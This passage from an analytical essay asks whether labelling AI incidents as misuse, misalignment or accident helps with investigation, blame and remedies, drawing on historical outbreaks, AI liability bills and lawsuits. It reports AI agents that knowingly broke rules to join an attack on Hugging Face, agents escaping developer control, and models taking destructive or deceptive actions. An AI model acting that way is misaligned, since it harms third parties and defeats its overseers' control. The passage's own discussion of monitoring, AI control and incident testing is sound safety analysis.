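The mistake did less harm to the medical response. Doctors treat salmonella the same way whoever spread it, and closing a salad bar protects customers from a careless cook as well as a poisoner. The mistake mattered more for prevention, because handwashing by kitchen staff would not have stopped a customer from contaminating the food again.

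Török and colleagues concluded that the poor refrigeration could have helped the bacteria grow but could not have caused the outbreak, and they found no evidence that sick employees had started it. The missing common source was therefore a clue that the first explanation was incomplete, though it did not prove sabotage. Under a rule like aviation's, officials would not have needed proof to ask the police to investigate.

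### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The officials in Oregon made an honest mistake, but the authorities in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) had a strong reason to prefer the wrong explanation. People in the Soviet city began to die of anthrax in April 1979, and officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible because people can catch anthrax by eating infected livestock. US intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons.

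Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, had considered the Soviet account plausible during the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to investigate, and they published their results in *Science* in 1994. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, so the team relied on other evidence, such as interviews with survivors and victims' families.

The researchers mapped where victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat was unlikely to have caused this pattern.

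Local pathologists had also secretly kept tissue samples from victims of the outbreak, which killed at least 66 people. In 1993, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Faina Abramova and colleagues analyzed 42 autopsies and showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

In 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused it. By then the false explanation had long protected a secret weapons programme from international pressure. It may also have led to more deaths. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release, so if the military had disclosed it immediately, doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before they had symptoms. The authorities did vaccinate many residents, which made sense however the disease had spread. But they also seized uninspected meat, which could not help anyone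 who had already inhaled the spores.

"Accident" would have been a more accurate label than "bad meat", since there is no sign that anyone meant to release the spores. But it would still have been incomplete, because the laboratory work that made the release possible was part of a deliberate and illegal programme to make biological weapons.

The case also shows the danger of letting the party responsible for an event choose its category. Meselson's team could correct the Soviet account because the victims' locations and the wind direction were evidence that did not depend on the government's honesty. Outsiders who study an AI incident often have no comparable evidence, since the company that ran the model usually holds the logs.

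### Where the labels helped

The five cases give different answers for the three uses.

| Case | Who investigates | Who is blamed | What is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 | Helped a little: the FBI assisted, but the safety investigators stayed in charge | Did not help: leaving intent open did not prevent a dispute | Did not help: nobody established a motive to act on |
| Germanwings 9525 | Helped: courts received the evidence quickly and the safety inquiry continued | Helped: the recordings cleared the captain and the aircraft | Mixed: it drew attention to the co-pilot's health, but the door had come from too narrow an idea of an attack |
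| Uber | Made little difference | Too broad: a court needed degrees of carelessness | Made little difference |
| Oregon | Harmed: the criminal investigation came a year late | Harmed: suspicion fell on restaurant workers | Mixed: immediate measures worked anyway, but better hygiene would not stop a poisoner |
| Sverdlovsk | Harmed: the false account helped to keep outsiders away | Harmed: it shielded the military | Mixed: vaccination made sense anyway, but seizing meat did not |

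Five famous cases cannot show how often such labels help, especially since two of them are famous because the first label was wrong. They suggest that a category of intent is most useful for deciding who else should investigate, though the benefit depends on what happens to the first investigation. In aviation, the police join when a crime is suspected, and the engineers keep working. In Oregon, accepting an innocent explanation left the people best able to investigate a crime without a case to pursue.

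Wrongly suspecting intent also does less harm than wrongly ruling it out. If air crash investigators alert the police unnecessarily, detectives lose a few days, but if health officials dismiss sabotage too soon, the culprits stay free and may try again. So it makes sense to require much less evidence for sharing a suspicion than for naming a cause, and to require the most for convicting somebody.

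OpenAI's on-call staff faced such a decision on 27 June 2026 and let testing continue despite the alarm about the agents' message board. A rule modelled on Annex 13 would have required them to tell a second team as soon as they suspected misaligned conduct, even if they did not yet know whether the model or the network was the cause.

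## Whether the category of an AI failure points to its remedy

Shah and colleagues grouped AI risks by the defences they require, so a developer that has identified an incident's category should also know roughly where to look for a fix. If so, the categories could be worth keeping even though they overlap and leave gaps.

### Seven defences compared

One way to check the claim is to ask which defences would make a simple example of each category less likely or less harmful. In the misuse example, a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack. In the misalignment example, an agent knowingly breaks a company's rules to finish an honest user's task. In the accident example, an agent overloads a power line with no way of knowing that the line needs maintenance.

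| Defence | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | No | No |
| Limiting access to vetted customers | Yes | No | No |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes | Only if the model tries to copy itself | No |
| Better oversight during training | Partly, through more accurate refusals | Yes | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Only if the monitor has facts that the model lacks |
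| Staged release, starting with a few users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven defences, only refusal training and access limits address just one category, and in both cases it is misuse.

The categories are somewhat better at ruling defences out. Knowing that a failure was an accident rules out four of the seven, while knowing that it was misalignment rules out two and knowing that it was misuse rules out none. Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, access limits might prevent some accidents by keeping a system in the hands of trained engineers.

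The list leaves out the remedy that best supports Shah and colleagues, a more capable model, which helps against accidents but also helps criminals.

### Choosing the right version of a defence

The count also depends on how finely one divides the defences. "Testing" can mean trying typical requests, hiring people to attack the model, or checking whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. These would be three defences if listed separately, each aimed mainly at one category. Monitoring divides similarly. A company looking for criminals watches accounts and requests, while one worried about misalignment watches the model's reasoning and actions. Knowing the category may therefore help a company quite a lot in deciding how to test or monitor, though little in deciding whether to do so.

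*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a public benchmark that tested whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in its input. The model revealed none when asked without examples, 51% after one example of a model giving an address away, and 84% after three. Testers who expected only ordinary users could therefore have passed a model that testers expecting an attacker would have failed. This supports Shah and colleagues' view that developers need to know whether they face an adversary.

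But Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, base their tests on the mechanism of a failure, not on anyone's intent. A model can leak personal data by repeating its input, reproducing something it memorised in training, or mixing up the data of different customers. The firm gives its worst severity rating when a model repeats 60% of the addresses in its input, but sets the threshold at 30% for memorised addresses, because people who typed in an address at least have some idea that the model has it.

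A developer could filter the model's output, remove addresses from the training data or keep customers' records apart. The choice depends much more on how the data leaked than on whether a thief sought the addresses or a customer received them by accident.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that almost all of the 74 or more existing classifications of AI risk list risks without showing how to turn one into a test with a graded result. Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial reason to stress this gap. Still, the email example suggests that an engineer who knows the mechanism of a failure is closer to a fix than one who knows only its category.

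### Remedies that make another danger worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the strongest argument for telling misuse and misalignment apart. They think many techniques for preventing misalignment plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

The concern here is future AI that surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task. If such a system had goals its designers did not intend, it might try to take power from humans, because power helps with almost any goal. If it reliably did what some group of people wanted, that group could use it to dominate everybody else. Large-scale misuse requires a fair amount of alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own aims.

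Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then consider how current techniques work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In representation engineering, researchers alter the model's activations directly to make it, for example, more honest or more helpful. Both give whoever applies them fine control over a model's behaviour. The developers of constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

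Developers also train models to be harmless, which should protect against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection shallow, since users keep finding prompts that get around it and a small amount of further training can remove it. They add that a model never trained to be helpful or honest would arguably be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training.

Corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people, raises the same problem. Safety researchers want it so that developers can repair a misaligned system, but anyone who seized control of a corrigible system could redirect it too.

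The two philosophers do not think the conflict is inevitable, and they allow several exceptions.

- In principle, a developer could align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. In practice, somebody might retrain the system to serve narrower interests.
- Research on robustness tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. It does not give anyone a new way to change the model's goals, so it has no equally direct route to misuse.
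- AI control, a set of methods for preventing damage even by a model that is trying to cause it, might also avoid the conflict.
- Many social measures could reduce both dangers at once. Examples are easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, checking who the customers are and making clear who is liable for harm.

Some social measures also reduce some risks while increasing others. Publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but it also lets more people misuse the model or run it without safeguards.

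Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They argue from how the techniques work, whereas a convincing test would measure the dangers of misuse and misalignment before and after a developer applied a technique. But their argument is plausible, and it gives developers a good reason to think about the two dangers separately.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is a weaker reason for giving each incident one category. Suppose a developer labels an incident "misalignment" and responds by training the model to follow its users' instructions more faithfully. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, the next criminal who gets past the refusals may find the model more useful. The developer would notice this only by checking whether the remedy makes misuse worse, even though the incident had nothing to do with misuse. On their argument, developers need to check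 every remedy against both misalignment and misuse, whatever they called the incident.

The argument also does little to separate misalignment from accidents.

### What California has to prove

Courts and legislatures also choose remedies, and the most prominent AI lawsuit of 2026 relies little on the three categories. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

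The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in an insecure environment without proper oversight, and that talk of "rogue" AI belongs to science fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

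The state still has to prove these allegations by showing what OpenAI knew, promised and failed to do. It does not have to establish whether the agents' conduct was misalignment or an accident. The models' tendencies matter mainly because the state says OpenAI knew that the models often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites has to keep the gate shut whether the dog is vicious or frightened.

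The category of a failure also doesn't determine whether it was foreseeable. An accident can be foreseeable even if the AI system had no information about the danger, because the people who ran it may have known. A company can also foresee some misuse, as the dispute over Adam Raine's death showed. But a developer might not foresee a new kind of misalignment. Before anyone had published the broad effects of training a model on insecure code, for example, a developer might not have foreseen them.

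In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses the agents themselves of "misusing" other people's computers. An AI safety researcher would not call that misuse, because no person wanted the harm.

### Liability for unintended actions

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A rule like that would treat misaligned and mistaken agents alike, so a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to show that the agents "knew" the attack was forbidden. The court could then avoid that question, which is probably the one that people who classify incidents are least likely to agree on.

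A court might still have to identify misuse, depending on whose intentions count. If "unintended" means that the developer did not want the harm, the developer would also be liable when its model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers. If it means that nobody wanted the harm, the developer could avoid liability by showing that the criminal wanted it. So a liability law may need to distinguish misuse from everything else, but it has little need to distinguish misalignment from accident.

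The draft's other main powers do not depend on the categories either. Hashim and colleagues say that government evaluators would test models inside AI companies, and that the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to help outsiders sue AI developers.

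Anthropic's proposal for a safety law sorts dangers by cause. It would let the government block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But the danger would have to come from the model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A medical model that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose because of an unnoticed fault does not obviously fit any of these causes.

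Such a list has some merit because it shows officials what to test for and limits a very broad power over private companies. But a legislature that adopted it would have to accept that the law would not cover some disastrous accidents.

### Who benefits from each label

People tend to look at the user when they hear "misuse", at careless operations when they hear "accident", and at faults in training when they hear "misalignment". The label can affect who pays for the fix, so the people who choose the label often have a stake in the choice.

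In its reply to California's lawsuit, OpenAI referred to "misaligned model activity" and said the state seemed to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, the Associated Press reports. A technical problem that the whole industry shares sounds more forgivable than a badly supervised test. The state, which has to show that OpenAI was at fault, calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out itself.

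In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of 15 states blames OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products are safe, which leaves open whether the company was incompetent or indifferent. According to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, Pennsylvania's attorney general said OpenAI had "released" the model, while OpenAI says it was an internal prototype never intended for the public. The difference matters for the remedy because stricter rules on public release would not stop a model from escaping before it is released.

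None of this proves bad faith. "Misaligned" fairly describes agents that wrote down that an attack was outside their task and then joined it, and OpenAI's terms did forbid the requests that it called misuse in the Raine case. But in both disputes, the company's preferred word draws attention away from its managers' decisions. Companies do not always keep the more comfortable label. Anthropic first blamed its break-ins mainly on operations and later concluded that its models had behaved badly, which is more awkward for a company that sells models to admit.

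Similar incentives can operate inside a company. If the label decides which team has to fix a failure, overworked alignment and operations teams each have a reason to classify it as the other's problem.

### A test of the claim

Researchers could test whether an incident's category points to its remedy by staging incidents whose causes they know. They might build 20 incidents of each category in a simulated company, then replay each one with no defence and with each defence in the table except staged release, which would be hard to simulate. Testing better oversight during training would require a separately trained model. Replaying each of the 60 incidents 50 times under each of the seven conditions would take 21,000 runs, far fewer than Anthropic searched when it first looked for break-ins.

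The replays would show how much harm each defence prevents in each incident. If incidents in the same category usually had the same best defence, and that defence differed between categories, Shah and colleagues would be right. Knowing the category would be little help if incidents within one category needed as wide a range of defences as incidents from different categories.

The researchers could then ask safety teams to choose two defences for each incident. One group of teams would get only a factual report, a second would get the report and the category, and a third would get the report and one sentence about the mechanism, such as "the agent had read the rule and broke it to finish the task". If the category helped, teams that had it would prevent more harm than teams with the report alone. If the sentence about the mechanism helped even more, companies would do better to record the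 mechanism instead of the category.

Researchers should also try every remedy on all 60 incidents, including those it was not designed for. This would test Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument directly. If a training method halved the harm from misaligned agents but made the simulated criminals more successful, developers would have to weigh the two effects before using it.

Researchers would also need to follow real incidents, because a simulation cannot easily reproduce a sales target or a manager who ignores a warning. For each incident, they would record the category, what the company changed and whether a similar failure happened again within a year. They should record the category before the company chooses a fix, so that the company cannot pick the label that matches the fix it already prefers.
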